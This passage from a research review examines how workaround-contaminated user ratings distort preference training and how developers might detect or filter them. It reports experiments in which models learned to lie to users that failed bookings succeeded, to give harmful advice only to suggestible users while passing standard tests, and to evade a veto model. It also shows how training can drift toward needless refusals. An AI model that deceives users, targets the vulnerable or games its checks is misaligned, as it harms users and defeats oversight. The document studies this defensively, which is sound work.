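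In Cursor's account, the model found a way around the penalty, and the company's own rule for discarding data made this possible. The account does not mention workarounds by users. The same could happen with refusals if a developer distrusts the feedback in conversations that contain a refusal and discards them all, while continuing to train on live data. An answer that satisfies the user earns +1, an answer that doesn't earns −1, and a refusal earns nothing because the conversation is discarded. If the model would satisfy the user only 30 percent of the time on some difficult request, answering earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. Training would push the model towards refusing that request, even if the policy allows the model to answer.

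The risk is greatest when a company trains in a continuous loop, as Cursor does, because the model's new behaviour changes which examples the rule discards next. If a developer filters a fixed dataset once, the model can't influence what is removed, but it still wouldn't learn when to refuse from a dataset without any conversations about refusals.

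## What controlled experiments show about slanted and useful feedback

OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT-4o doesn't establish how much the thumbs-up reward contributed, because the same update changed several other things. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes this as a general problem. Most evidence that preference training makes models more sycophantic is observational, and it is often unclear whether the reward, the training algorithm or their interaction is responsible. In an experiment, researchers can decide in advance which users give misleading ratings, then see what the model learns from them.

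### Simulated users and a booking tool that always failed

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did this with simulated users in four kinds of conversation. Some users wanted to book a ticket, table or hotel room. Others talked to a chatbot therapist about problems such as gambling, asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, or asked about politics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations so that the model being trained would never see the same one twice.

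Training started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and a second AI model took the user's point of view and rated its responses from 1 to 10. The team kept the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They trained the model on these with KTO and used the updated model in the next round.

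The booking conversations most closely resemble a product constraint. The booking tool always returned an error that the model could see but the user could not, and users tended to give low ratings when the model admitted it. The model soon learned to tell users that their bookings had succeeded. Sometimes it acted as if it had never tried to book, or questioned whether the trip was a good idea.

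Those low ratings are contaminated labels because the user disliked the failed booking, but training treated the rating as a judgement of an honest message. The earlier claim that training could reward a model for answering as if a limit didn't exist was only an inference. It happened in this experiment, although the users were simulated and weren't trying to get round anything.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and sometimes spread to other tasks. A model trained only on the conversations about trying something harmful also began to lie about bookings, but training on political questions did not have this effect. Williams and colleagues found the same general pattern in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

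### When only 2 percent of users give bad feedback

In those experiments, every user rewarded the bad behaviour. The team then changed the therapy conversations so that only some users did. The model could read background notes on each user that described those who rewarded harmful advice as easily led and the others as independent. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to give it to them while advising everyone else appropriately.

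In one test, two versions of a restaurant owner called Mateo, one independent and one suggestible, used identical words to ask a model for help with his temper. The model encouraged the independent Mateo to explore the causes of his anger, but told the suggestible one to yell at his staff and family more often.

In follow-up tests where half the users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to tell the groups apart by whether they liked red or blue, even though the notes didn't mention suggestibility. When the opening messages differed only subtly or not at all, the model could use what the user wrote next, but it made more mistakes. In those cases, it behaved harmfully in about 75 percent of conversations with users who rewarded harmful advice and 20 percent with the rest.

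Jailbreakers also differ visibly from other users, for example in the prompts they paste. A model trained on their ratings could comply more often with those prompts while staying strict on others, and a test on ordinary prompts might miss the change. In the experiment, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2 percent of users rewarding harmful advice.

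Two percent of another dataset may not be enough to change a model. In this experiment, the users rewarded harmful advice consistently, and training used only the most extreme ratings. If training keeps only the top-rated sixteenth of all conversations, a group that produces 2 percent of them and always gives the highest ratings can account for up to 32 percent of those kept. A developer who trained on every conversation would give the group much less weight. But real products may select conversations in a similar way, since so few users press a rating button.

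The simulation was also harsher than most products, because the tool never worked and users who took a harmful action always had a good experience afterwards. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that only experiments in real settings could show whether, and how often, these behaviours occur there.

### Why vetoing bad examples sometimes backfired

One remedy is to remove conversations in which a user approved of bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check the selected conversations and veto harmful ones. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale with a low threshold, and a version that used vetoed conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. The veto often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best.

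In the booking conversations, the veto stopped the model from learning to claim falsely that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking. One user wanted a film festival pass but worried about reading subtitles. The model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer before committing to a pass. It still avoided mentioning the booking tool's error, but in a way the veto model was less likely to catch. The team had told the veto model that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive, but this didn't seem to help much.

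The veto failed differently in the therapy and political conversations. It removed much of the harmful material, and most of what remained was borderline. Training on the remainder still produced a harmful model, perhaps because the borderline examples were slanted in the same direction as the removed ones.

A filter for workarounds could fail in either way. If a developer removed every thumbs-up for an answer to an obvious jailbreak, the remaining thumbs-ups would include some for answers to better disguised requests, and training on them would still reward compliance.

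Mixing publicly available safety data into the training set didn't solve the problem either. Even when this data made up 75 percent of the training examples, the therapy model remained harmful. It did score better on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those tests could have thought the problem was fixed.

### Random and systematic errors compared

Those experiments don't show whether slanted ratings do more damage than the same number of careless ones. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, compared the two in a simulation where they knew the true preferences. Each response had a set of numerical features, and the true preference was a direction in the space of those features. The team flipped 10 to 40 percent of the labels, either at random or according to a feature unrelated to the true preference. They measured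 the angle between the true direction and the one a simple version of DPO learned.

With correct labels, the learned direction was about 9 degrees off in both set-ups. On average, random flips increased the error to 22 degrees, and flips that followed a feature increased it to 34 degrees.

The team also tried a standard correction that uses the overall flip rate. It brought the size of the learned preferences closer to the truth but left both angles almost unchanged. In the earlier refusal example, random flips shrank the score gap, and a developer who knows the flip rate can scale the gap back to its proper size. Scaling doesn't help if the score points the wrong way. Even the best method in the comparison was 32 degrees off when the flips depended on a feature.

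Random errors still do harm. Luo and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on about 20,000 preference pairs, some with randomly flipped labels, and compared its answers with those of a model trained on the original labels. A win rate of 50 percent would mean the two were equally good. The win rate was 45.9 percent with 10 percent of the labels flipped and 34.5 percent with 30 percent flipped. *TUR-DPO* (2026) reports a similar decline on school mathematics problems, where DPO's win rate fell from 58.7 percent with clean labels to 42.1 percent with 30 percent flipped.

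Reward models may be less sensitive to random labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 0.804 on a standard benchmark when a quarter of its training labels were random, 0.757 when half were, and 0.532, close to chance, when all were. Its scores on safety questions stayed high until every label was random. Careless clicks on refusals might therefore do fairly little harm, as long as they are random.

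The same experiments found that a systematic shift in the ratings hardly mattered. This makes sense if the shift affects all responses alike, since someone who rates every response one step too high still ranks the better one first. A slant can do damage only if it favours one kind of response over another, as a dislike of refusals does.

Real errors are harder to sort into the two types. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flagged 39 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used human preference dataset, as probably noisy. Some of those labels may reflect sincere disagreement, which is more common when a prompt is complex or ambiguous.

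In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied inconsistent annotators in two preference datasets. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. They conclude that the inconsistency skewed the ratings in particular directions. Developers therefore can't assume that careless ratings will cancel out.

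### Scattered workarounds and shared habits

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that when conditions affect many raters in the same way, the raters err in the same direction and the reward model learns their errors. In its example, such a shift raises the probability of preferring one response from 50 to 53 percent. The same shift would occur if 6 percent of raters always chose one kind of response and the rest were evenly split (6 plus half of the remaining 94 is 53).

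The resulting gap in scores is small, at ln(0.53/0.47) = 0.12, but training can magnify it. Under the DPO formula, a score gap changes the odds between two kinds of response by this factor:

change in odds = e^(gap / β)

Williams and colleagues set β to 0.1 in their KTO training. With the same value in DPO, the factor is e^1.2, or about 3.3. A model that initially gave the two kinds of response equally often would end up giving the favoured kind 77 percent of the time. This theoretical limit assumes that training continues until the model fits the labels exactly.

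If the 6 percent were evenly divided between the two kinds of response, there would be no shift. Many workarounds are probably closer to this even split, including automatic clicks on shuffled answers. One user gives a thumbs-up to the last piece of a canal report, and another gives one to the last piece of a computer program. Scattered labels like these should have less effect than the same number of coordinated ones.

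But users who react in the same way to the same limit can produce matching labels without coordinating. Refusals tend to be worded alike, so users who dislike different refusals are all voting against similar text. A length cap cuts off everyone's long answers, and if a successful jailbreak spreads online, many users may reward answers to nearly the same prompt.

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that labels based only on quality can still teach a model to favour an irrelevant feature if that feature is more common in the better responses. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 responses increased the feature's frequency from 11 to 33 percent when the link between the feature and quality was weak, but didn't increase it when the link was negligible.

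In another test, consistent pairs made up only 5 percent of an otherwise ordinary dataset and still had a clear effect. Deliberate poisoning through ratings poses the same risk, because it too can work with a fairly small number of consistent labels.

### Do complaints make better training data?

Discarding feedback is also a loss if the feedback contains something the model can't learn elsewhere. Liu and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini write two sets of new answers to requests whose original answers had drawn complaints. They gave it the original answer and the complaint for one set, and only the original request for the other.

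A reward model then compared the answers. For the LMSYS conversations, new answers written with the complaint beat the originals 89 percent of the time, and new answers written from scratch beat them 81 percent of the time. But when the two new versions were compared directly, the one written with the complaint won only 48 percent of the time. That fell to 19 percent when the reward model was given only the original request.

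The team also fine-tuned two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations for each method. They tested the resulting models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-turn questions written by people, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex questions from real users. GPT-4 graded the answers.

| Conversations and model | MT-Bench, from scratch | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, from scratch | WildBench, with complaint |
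|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved three of the four MT-Bench scores and made no real difference to the other, but it lowered all four WildBench scores. Vicuna ended up below its WildBench score of 26.0 from before any of this training. Mistral had started at −19.0 and gained a lot with or without the complaints, mostly from learning to imitate a stronger model.

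Liu and colleagues also tried a simpler method, closer to training on thumbs ratings. They used KTO to encourage responses that had drawn praise and discourage those that had drawn complaints. Vicuna's MT-Bench score hardly changed, and its WildBench score fell to 21.3 with LMSYS feedback and 24.3 with WildChat feedback. Mistral improved considerably with WildChat feedback, reaching 11.7 on WildBench, but barely changed on that test with LMSYS feedback. Some of the weakness may come from the automatic labeller. In conversations the team had fully labelled by hand, about 39 percent of the messages it marked as feedback contained none.

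One possible explanation for the WildBench results is that its requests are already clear and detailed, and a model trained to guess what users left unsaid may follow such requests less closely. In the vegan pasta example, if a stronger model rewrites the first recipe to be vegan, training teaches the assistant to give vegan recipes to people who asked only for pasta. Workarounds could have stranger effects. If the stronger model uses the nurse's second message to rewrite the answer to her first question, the assistant may learn to answer questions about painkillers with scenes from a crime novel.

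### The case that judges miss the benefit

Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that user feedback is useful and that the usual way of testing it hides the benefit. They had a large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) revise answers with and without the user's feedback. A third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had fixed the problem the user raised.

On 1,000 cases of real feedback, the large model fixed 89 percent of the problems with feedback and 70 percent without it. The small model fixed 53 percent with feedback and 26 percent without it. Yet when the judge compared the revisions directly, it preferred those written without feedback.

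The team then looked only at cases in which the revision with feedback had fixed the problem and the other had not. The judge chose the revision that fixed the problem in only 34 percent of the large model's 215 cases and 54 percent of the small model's 274. The team's analysis suggests that judges favour changes of style over corrections of content. If so, the reward model that compared Liu and colleagues' rewritten answers may have undervalued the complaints, and so may GPT-4 when it graded their trained models.

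However, the evidence from real conversations has a serious weakness. People who checked 63 of the judge's verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the problem had low agreement with the judge (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Verdicts of this kind determined both the improvement rates and which cases counted as decisive, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes in the direct comparisons could be mistakes in selecting those cases. The test also favours revisions written with the feedback, because it checks whether a revision dealt with the user's complaint, and the other revisions were written without access to that complaint. A revision could pass even if the complaint was wrong.

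The team's tests on deliberately damaged answers are more reliable because the correct fix was known and agreement with human checks was high (0.81). They took good answers to difficult questions, mostly on coding and mathematics, and introduced an error such as a reversed condition or a missing step. They then varied how much the feedback revealed, and tested the two middle levels on a smaller sample.

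| What the feedback revealed | Large model fixed the error | Small model fixed the error |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem was | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

A bare thumbs-down provides about as much information as the second row, so it is somewhat useful, but an explanation is much more useful. The complaints in this experiment were always correct, which real users' complaints are not. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used the feedback only to revise individual answers. They expect the benefit to carry over to training but did not test this.

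### What this means for workarounds

The two sets of results are compatible, because a complaint can help a model repair one answer and still be a poor guide to how it should answer the next person who asks the same question. Liu and colleagues' results are a reason not to train on every complaint as if it applied to everyone, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results are a reason to keep complaints, especially when the user explains what went wrong.

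Neither test distinguishes a mistaken refusal from a valid one. If a user complains about a valid refusal and the revised answer complies, a judge that checks only whether the revision addressed the complaint would count it as a success. Don-Yehiya and colleagues first removed complaints that wouldn't apply to other users, but that filter didn't check whether the original answer followed a developer's policy.

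The judge's errors matter most for over-refusals. In a further test on the damaged answers, Gemini 3 Flash judged which of the small model's revisions had fixed the error. It was right 87.7 percent of the time on errors it could fix without feedback, but only 72.2 percent of the time on errors for which it had needed feedback. Similarly, if an assistant wrongly refuses the nurse's question, her complaint may teach it something it would not work out alone, but a similar model acting as judge might not recognise the improvement.

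## Finding workarounds in conversation logs

A developer who wants to treat workarounds differently from other feedback has to find them first. Analysts of business software have worked on this problem for about a decade, mostly using event logs, which record each step in a process, when it happened and which case it belonged to.

### Comparing the log with the rules

According to Zaheri and colleagues, a common approach is to compare the intended process with what users did. Beerepoot, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Seeing the Signs of Workarounds*, tried this at a large Dutch hospital. They had a list of 51 workarounds from interviews and observations at five other healthcare organisations, and they used the hospital's official handbook to define the intended process. With a team from the hospital, they chose eight workarounds and worked out what each would look like in the log.

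Some of the resulting rules were simple. Nurses were supposed to measure patients' vital signs before nine in the morning and enter them in the system immediately, so a measurement taken at 8:00 and entered at 11:04 counted as a workaround. Nurses were also supposed to refer patients who scored 3 or more on a malnutrition test to a dietician, so referring a patient who scored 1 counted too.

Workarounds were harder to detect in one-time medication orders. These let a nurse order medicine in an emergency without a doctor's prescription, but nurses also used them when a doctor was unavailable or not ready to enter the prescription. A single order looks the same in both situations, so Beerepoot and colleagues compared wards and flagged orders from those where one-time orders made up an unusually large share of the total. This comparison can suggest that a ward relies on the workaround, but it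 can't identify which orders were workarounds, and it would also flag a ward that had more emergencies.

The team discussed its findings with hospital staff and surveyed nurse representatives, six of whom replied, but it did not calculate how often the rules were wrong. Rules like these also miss some workarounds. In *A process mining-based analysis of business process work-arounds* (2016), Outmazgin and Soffer could detect four of six general types of workaround in five real processes. The other two left no trace in the event logs. *Using process mining for workarounds analysis in context* (2023), a study at a smaller company, found that incomplete descriptions of the intended process made workarounds harder to detect, and that people still had to interpret the results.

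### Detectors that learn from examples

Weinzierl, Wolf and colleagues trained neural networks to find workarounds in three public event logs in *Detecting Workarounds in Business Processes* (2020), and in four logs in a later version, *Detecting temporal workarounds in business processes* (2022). One network removes noisy cases and a second sorts the rest into types of workaround, according to the review *Machine learning in business process management* (2024). The method worked best on standardised processes with few variations and many different activities. However, Beerepoot and colleagues point out that the 2020 study had added artificial deviations to its logs. A detector that finds these might do worse on employees' real workarounds.

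*Whetting the SWORD* (van der Waal, van de Weerd and colleagues, 2024) provides the most useful accuracy figure, which comes from a hospital. The study combined several warning signs of workarounds in a simple statistical model and used active learning, in which the model picks the cases it would learn most from and an expert labels only those. After 10 to 15 labelled cases, the model's F1 score settled at about 0.75. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are real workarounds, with recall, the share of real workarounds that the model flags. A score of 0.75 could mean that both are 75 percent.

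Scores can be much lower when the target is any anomaly in a log. In *Neuro-Symbolic Process Anomaly Detection* (2026), F1 scores on artificial logs ranged from 0.23 to 0.66, partly because rare but permitted behaviour is hard to tell from a real anomaly. The paper's method beat a standard neural network on seven of the eight logs, so the low scores aren't due only to a poor detector. *Detecting Undesired Process Behavior by Means of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) also tested its detector mainly on artificial logs, because a controlled test needs deviations that are known in advance.

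### What carries over to chat

A conversation has no prescribed sequence, so there is usually no intended process to compare it with. The closest equivalent to the hospital's handbook is the developer's policy, but that describes how the assistant should behave, not the order in which users should ask for things. The comparison works only for parts of a product that have fixed steps, such as a screen with two answers, where the user is meant to read both and then choose.

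Chat logs also lack the conditions that suited Weinzierl and colleagues' method. They contain only a few kinds of event, such as a message, a regeneration or a rating, and conversations vary almost without limit because people can type anything.

The order in which Beerepoot and colleagues worked would transfer better to conversation logs. A developer could first interview users about how they get past the assistant's limits, then list the workarounds and search the logs for each one. Comparing groups of users could also help. If people who use one feature regenerate answers five times as often as everyone else, something is probably obstructing them, even if no single regeneration looks suspicious.

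Active learning would be harder to transfer to chat logs. A hospital expert can often recognise what a colleague was trying to do, but someone reading a chat log may have no idea why a stranger reworded a question. The user knows, but asking users to explain would add another compulsory question, which they might also work around.

### Signals a chat log could hold

The signals below are proposals based on the workarounds described so far. Each could point to a workaround, but innocent behaviour can produce the same record.

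| Signal | Possible workaround | Innocent behaviour that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| A constraint fired shortly before the rating | The user got past a refusal or cap and rated the result | The user accepted the refusal, asked about something else and rated that answer |
| A near-repeat of the request after the constraint | The nurse asks about painkillers again as a novelist | The user corrects a typo or explains what they meant |
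| A task split into parts or put in a new frame | The user asks for a forbidden answer piece by piece | A writer drafts one chapter at a time, or really is a novelist |
| Repeated regeneration | The user keeps trying until the model stops refusing | The user wants several birthday poems to choose from |
| A very fast rating | The user clicks to dismiss the question | The answer is short, or the user read it as it appeared |

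The first signal is the most valuable because it shows that there was an obstacle. Length caps and usage caps are easy to record because the product's own software enforces them. A refusal is ordinary text from the model, so the developer needs a classifier to find it. Kireyev's experience with GPT-4o-mini's partial refusals suggests that classifiers can disagree widely about what counts as a refusal.

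A program can find near-repeats by measuring how similar two messages are. But the nurse's second message adds a plot and a character, which makes it less like her first. A similarity threshold low enough to flag it would also flag many messages from people who were just clarifying a request.

To find fast ratings, a developer has to define what counts as fast. In their form experiment, Zaheri and colleagues divided the time each participant took to save an awkward record by that person's average time for an ordinary one. They chose the type of average to suit how the person's times were distributed. A chat developer could compare each rating with the same user's usual speed on answers of similar length. This would avoid flagging naturally quick readers as careless, but it would miss someone who always clicks without reading.

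A refusal, a near-repeat and a thumbs-up together should be stronger evidence of a workaround than any one of them alone. But they can't distinguish the nurse, whose question the policy may allow, from someone disguising a forbidden request. A workaround also doesn't prove that the user did anything wrong. The Dutch nurses made some of their referrals to a dietician for patients who had trouble swallowing, a problem the malnutrition score could miss.

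### How well models recognise feedback

An automatic labeller has to recognise feedback before it can find workarounds in it. Liu and colleagues tested this first step on conversations they had labelled in full by hand. Their agreement with each other was good, with a kappa of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 when they also had to choose the category.

GPT-4o-mini did much worse. When it labelled every user message after the first, it correctly judged whether a message contained feedback 41.6 percent of the time. Its precision was 61.1 percent and its recall 35.9 percent, so it missed nearly two-thirds of the feedback.

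Together, these three figures imply that about 67 percent of the messages contained feedback, so a program that marked every message as feedback would have been right more often than GPT-4o-mini. The figures may not be exact, though, because GPT-4o-mini's reported accuracy was higher, at 55.4 percent, when it had to distinguish praise, negative feedback and no feedback. That is impossible if both scores come from the same answers, since any message given the correct one of those three labels is also correctly classified as containing feedback or not.

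GPT-4o-mini found 69.2 percent of the feedback when it was given only short exchanges that always ended in feedback. On full conversations, replacing an earlier prompt with one that included examples raised recall from 27.0 to 35.9 percent but lowered precision from 76.0 to 61.1 percent. Developers might get better results by giving the model one exchange at a time, although the short exchanges were also an easier test.

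GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and current models are far more capable, so its scores probably understate what a developer could achieve now. But newer models still have trouble with related tasks, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did when it judged revised answers for Don-Yehiya and colleagues.

A labeller also has to work out which answer the user means. Liu and colleagues assumed that feedback always concerned the most recent response, but they note that users sometimes want to revise an earlier one. The canal user's thumbs-up would be hard to label for the same reason. A better language model can help with ambiguous wording, but it can't supply information that the user never typed.

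### Why most flags could be false

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a developer has 100,000 labelled turns and workarounds have contaminated 3 percent of the labels. A detector that catches 70 percent of the contaminated labels and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest would flag 2,100 contaminated labels and 4,850 clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
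|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated by a workaround | 2,100 | 900 | 3,000 |
| Everything else | 4,850 | 92,150 | 97,000 |
| Total | 6,950 | 93,050 | 100,000 |

Only 2,100 of the 6,950 flagged turns are contaminated, a precision of 30 percent. If the developer discarded every flagged turn, 900 of the remaining 93,050 (0.97 percent) would still be contaminated. The filter would remove 70 percent of the contaminated labels, along with 5 percent of the good ones.

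That tradeoff might be reasonable if the missed labels were a random sample, but they probably wouldn't be. A crude jailbreak is easier to spot than a well-disguised request. Similarly, in a hospital log, an override is easier to spot than a clean scan of a barcode on a doorjamb. The remaining 900 labels could all reward the same kind of disguise.

The assumed false-alarm rate may also be too low. This detector could match the hospital detector's F1 score with, for example, 75 percent precision and 75 percent recall. To reach those figures, it could wrongly flag only about 8 in every 1,000 ordinary turns.

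Searching a smaller set of turns would help more than a modest improvement in the detector. In the earlier invented example, users who always prefer compliance supplied 1,000 of the 2,500 labels about refusals. If the detector ran only on those 2,500, and its error rates were no higher there than elsewhere, it would catch 700 of the contaminated labels and wrongly flag 75 others, for a precision of 90 percent. But innocently rewording a question after a refusal looks much like disguising one, so the false-alarm rate could be much higher. At 30 percent, precision would fall to 61 percent.

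Another way to reduce false alarms is to filter out innocent behaviour first. *Using process mining to detect workarounds*, a thesis based on a Dutch hospital, looked for staff who opened patient records for purposes other than the official one. It repeatedly identified patterns of legitimate access and excluded them, so the remaining cases were more likely to be real workarounds. A chat developer could similarly exclude regenerations of requests for poems or names, where people often want several versions. But users can also disguise forbidden requests as poems, and a filter that excludes poems would miss those requests.

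### Complaints lost to false alarms

The 4,850 false alarms would fall disproportionately on users the assistant has served badly. These users are more likely to rephrase, regenerate and object, which are the behaviors a workaround detector flags.

Suppose that 10,000 of the 97,000 ordinary turns are genuine complaints, and that 3,000 of these are wrongly flagged. Discarding all the flagged turns would remove 30 percent of the genuine complaints but only about 2 percent of the other ordinary turns. The remaining training data would then overstate how satisfied the product's users are.

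A detector would be especially likely to flag complaints about over-refusals by mistake, because they follow a constraint and often come with a reworded request. Some groups could also lose more of their feedback than others. For example, people writing in a second language may need more attempts to make themselves understood, and a detector might mistake those attempts for workarounds. Developers would still have to decide what to do with flagged examples, but deleting them discards more genuine feedback when the false-alarm rate is high.

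### What detection costs in privacy

To detect most of these signals, a company would need to log timings, abandoned attempts and which constraints were triggered, as well as each prompt, response and rating. Following a jailbreak from one conversation to the next, as Kireyev did in WildChat, requires an identifier that links each user's conversations, which makes the log less private.

Hospital logs are in some ways easier to protect than chat logs. Beerepoot and colleagues' rules needed only times, scores and activity names, and the hospital pseudonymised the data before sharing it. A chat message can identify its writer even after a company removes the account name, for example when someone pastes in a CV or describes an unusual illness. Liu and colleagues warn that training on human conversations can leak private information, and searching for workarounds gives a company a reason to examine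 those conversations more closely.

The flagged conversations may also be unusually sensitive. People get refusals when they ask about subjects such as drugs, self-harm or crime, so a file of suspected workarounds would partly list people who kept asking about them. If the company's employees checked every flag in the illustrative dataset, they would read 4,850 turns from people who had not contaminated the data.

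Another risk is that a company will use a detector built to clean training data to identify accounts to warn or suspend. Users who expected this might stop giving feedback or take their requests to another product. The thesis on patient records shows how close the two purposes are, because its method for understanding workarounds also identifies staff who may have opened records without a good reason.

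A company could reduce these risks by calculating the signals inside the product and storing only the results, such as "rated within two seconds" or "followed a refusal". It could also delete the link between conversations after comparing them. But if it doesn't keep the text, it can't check later which results were wrong.

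## Removing, correcting or down-weighting contaminated feedback

A developer who doubts a label can delete it, change it or make it count for less. Researchers have tested all three options, but on labels that were wrong for reasons other than workarounds. Most of the methods check a label against something else, such as other users' labels or a second model's output, and they can fail when both are biased in the same direction.

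### Judging the user or the label

A suspicious label may be a single mistake or part of a user's habit. Ju, Xu and colleagues built the SafetyMix benchmark to compare filters that look at single labels with filters that look at users (*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, 2022). Simulated users supplied about ten messages each, 200 in total, and labelled each one safe or unsafe. Half the users always labelled correctly. The others made errors in a set pattern, such as labelling at random. The team trained a small model on these labels and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled messages.

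To find bad labels, the team trained models on part of the data and used them to predict the labels in the rest. One filter removed every label that disagreed with the prediction. Another removed all of a user's labels if too many of them disagreed, and a third combined the two. The table shows the trained model's error rate under each filter.

| What the unreliable half did | No filter | Remove labels | Remove users | Combined | Perfect filter |
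|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed most labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Labelled mostly at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Marked everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Sent only subtly unsafe messages and marked them safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

The combined filter did best or tied for best in the first three cases. Removing whole users did worse on its own because it also discarded the correct labels that most unreliable users gave. Random labelling, the closest match to careless clicking, did the least damage and was easy to filter.

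The users who marked subtly unsafe messages as safe resemble jailbreakers who give a thumbs-up to every forbidden answer. Every filter that removed labels did worse against these users than no filter. Removing whole users deleted 63 percent of the bad labels and no good ones, but the error rate still rose to 38 percent. Ju and colleagues don't explain this figure, but they suggest that part of the difficulty was that the data contained no correctly labelled messages of this kind, which deleting wrong labels can't supply.

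The team also tested filters on 527 messages that people had sent to Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot. A filter that scored each message partly on the user's other messages found poor ones more accurately than one that scored each message alone. But these users had not labelled anything, so the test did not cover bad ratings.

Judging users by how often they disagree with a model could also exclude the wrong people from chat feedback. If the assistant keeps refusing a nurse's questions by mistake, she will often disagree with it, and a filter might discard all her feedback.

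### Deleting, flipping or discounting labels

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four public preference datasets. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO on each cleaned dataset and on the original. GPT-4o then compared the models' answers, and a separate reward model scored them.

The most reliable method used a committee of six public reward models and deleted a label when more than half of them preferred the response marked as rejected. This raised the average score on all four datasets, for example from 6.32 to 8.48 on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. Flipping these labels instead of deleting them lowered the score on that dataset to 3.18.

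To find out why flipping did worse, Yeh and Li read 50 flagged examples from another dataset. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question, which led to generic or invented answers. Reversing the order of two bad answers doesn't make either good, and some of the flagged labels were already right. Similarly, if a ChatGPT user had to choose between two wrong answers, flipping that choice would only record a preference for the other wrong answer.

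Yeh and Li conclude that removing 20 to 30 percent of the data works best, but removing 10 percent gave the highest average score in four of their eight comparisons. The effect of cleaning also depended on the training method. With KTO, which suits thumbs ratings, the committee's deletions lowered the average score on the safety dataset from 3.83 to 3.37, although GPT-4o still rated the new model's answers as equal or better in 63.5 percent of comparisons.

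Nobody knew which labels in these datasets were wrong, so Yeh and Li could measure each method's effect on the trained model but not how many good labels it deleted. This matters for refusals because, if the six reward models were trained on labels from people who disliked being refused, their votes could delete labels that correctly preferred a valid refusal. A reward model with the same bias would then score the resulting assistant highly.

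A developer can also keep a suspicious label but reduce its weight. Luo and colleagues tried this on the 1.5-billion-parameter model they had trained with randomly flipped labels. Their method flagged 30 to 31 percent of the flipped labels, along with 11 to 13 percent of the correct ones, so at most half of its flags were right. When so many flags are wrong, lowering a label's weight is safer than reversing it.

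On average, answers from the resulting models won 54.1 percent of comparisons against a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. However, the new method's answers also won 52.8 percent when the team had flipped no labels, so part of its advantage came from something other than finding flips.

### Rewriting the preferred answer

Some methods use a user's complaint to write a better answer, so the developer doesn't have to rely on the user's rating of the answers they saw. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this with WildChat conversations to build the dataset that DRIFT later used. GPT-4 looked for 18 signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, then summarised what each user seemed to want. The answer that caused dissatisfaction became the rejected response, and GPT-4 wrote the preferred one using the summary as instructions. In a second version, the model being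 trained wrote both responses.

Some users want harmful things, so Shi and colleagues added "The response should be safe" to the prompt for the preferred answer. They also used OpenAI's moderation tool to remove some conversations. They warn that these precautions are not foolproof, and give the example of a user who asks for unfiltered responses.

The safety instruction affects only the preferred answer. In the version that keeps the original response, a valid refusal that a user complained about would still be the rejected answer, as in DRIFT. For the nurse, the instruction could make things worse by encouraging a second refusal of a question that the policy allows. The moderation filter would probably let through many complaints about refusals, since the same company's tool did not flag most of the refused prompts in Pasch's data.

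The method improved general helpfulness. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult technical questions, Microsoft's small Phi 3 model won 15.4 percent of comparisons with a reference model before training and 32.4 percent afterwards. Much of this gain probably came from learning to imitate GPT-4, since training on GPT-4's answers to prompts from a standard dataset raised the figure to 30.5 percent. Shi and colleagues write that their data consistently beat the standard dataset, but Qwen 2 scored slightly lower on two of the three benchmarks when trained on the GPT-4 version of their data than when trained on the standard dataset. None of the three benchmarks is designed to measure whether a model refuses when it should.

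### Deciding which complaints apply to everyone

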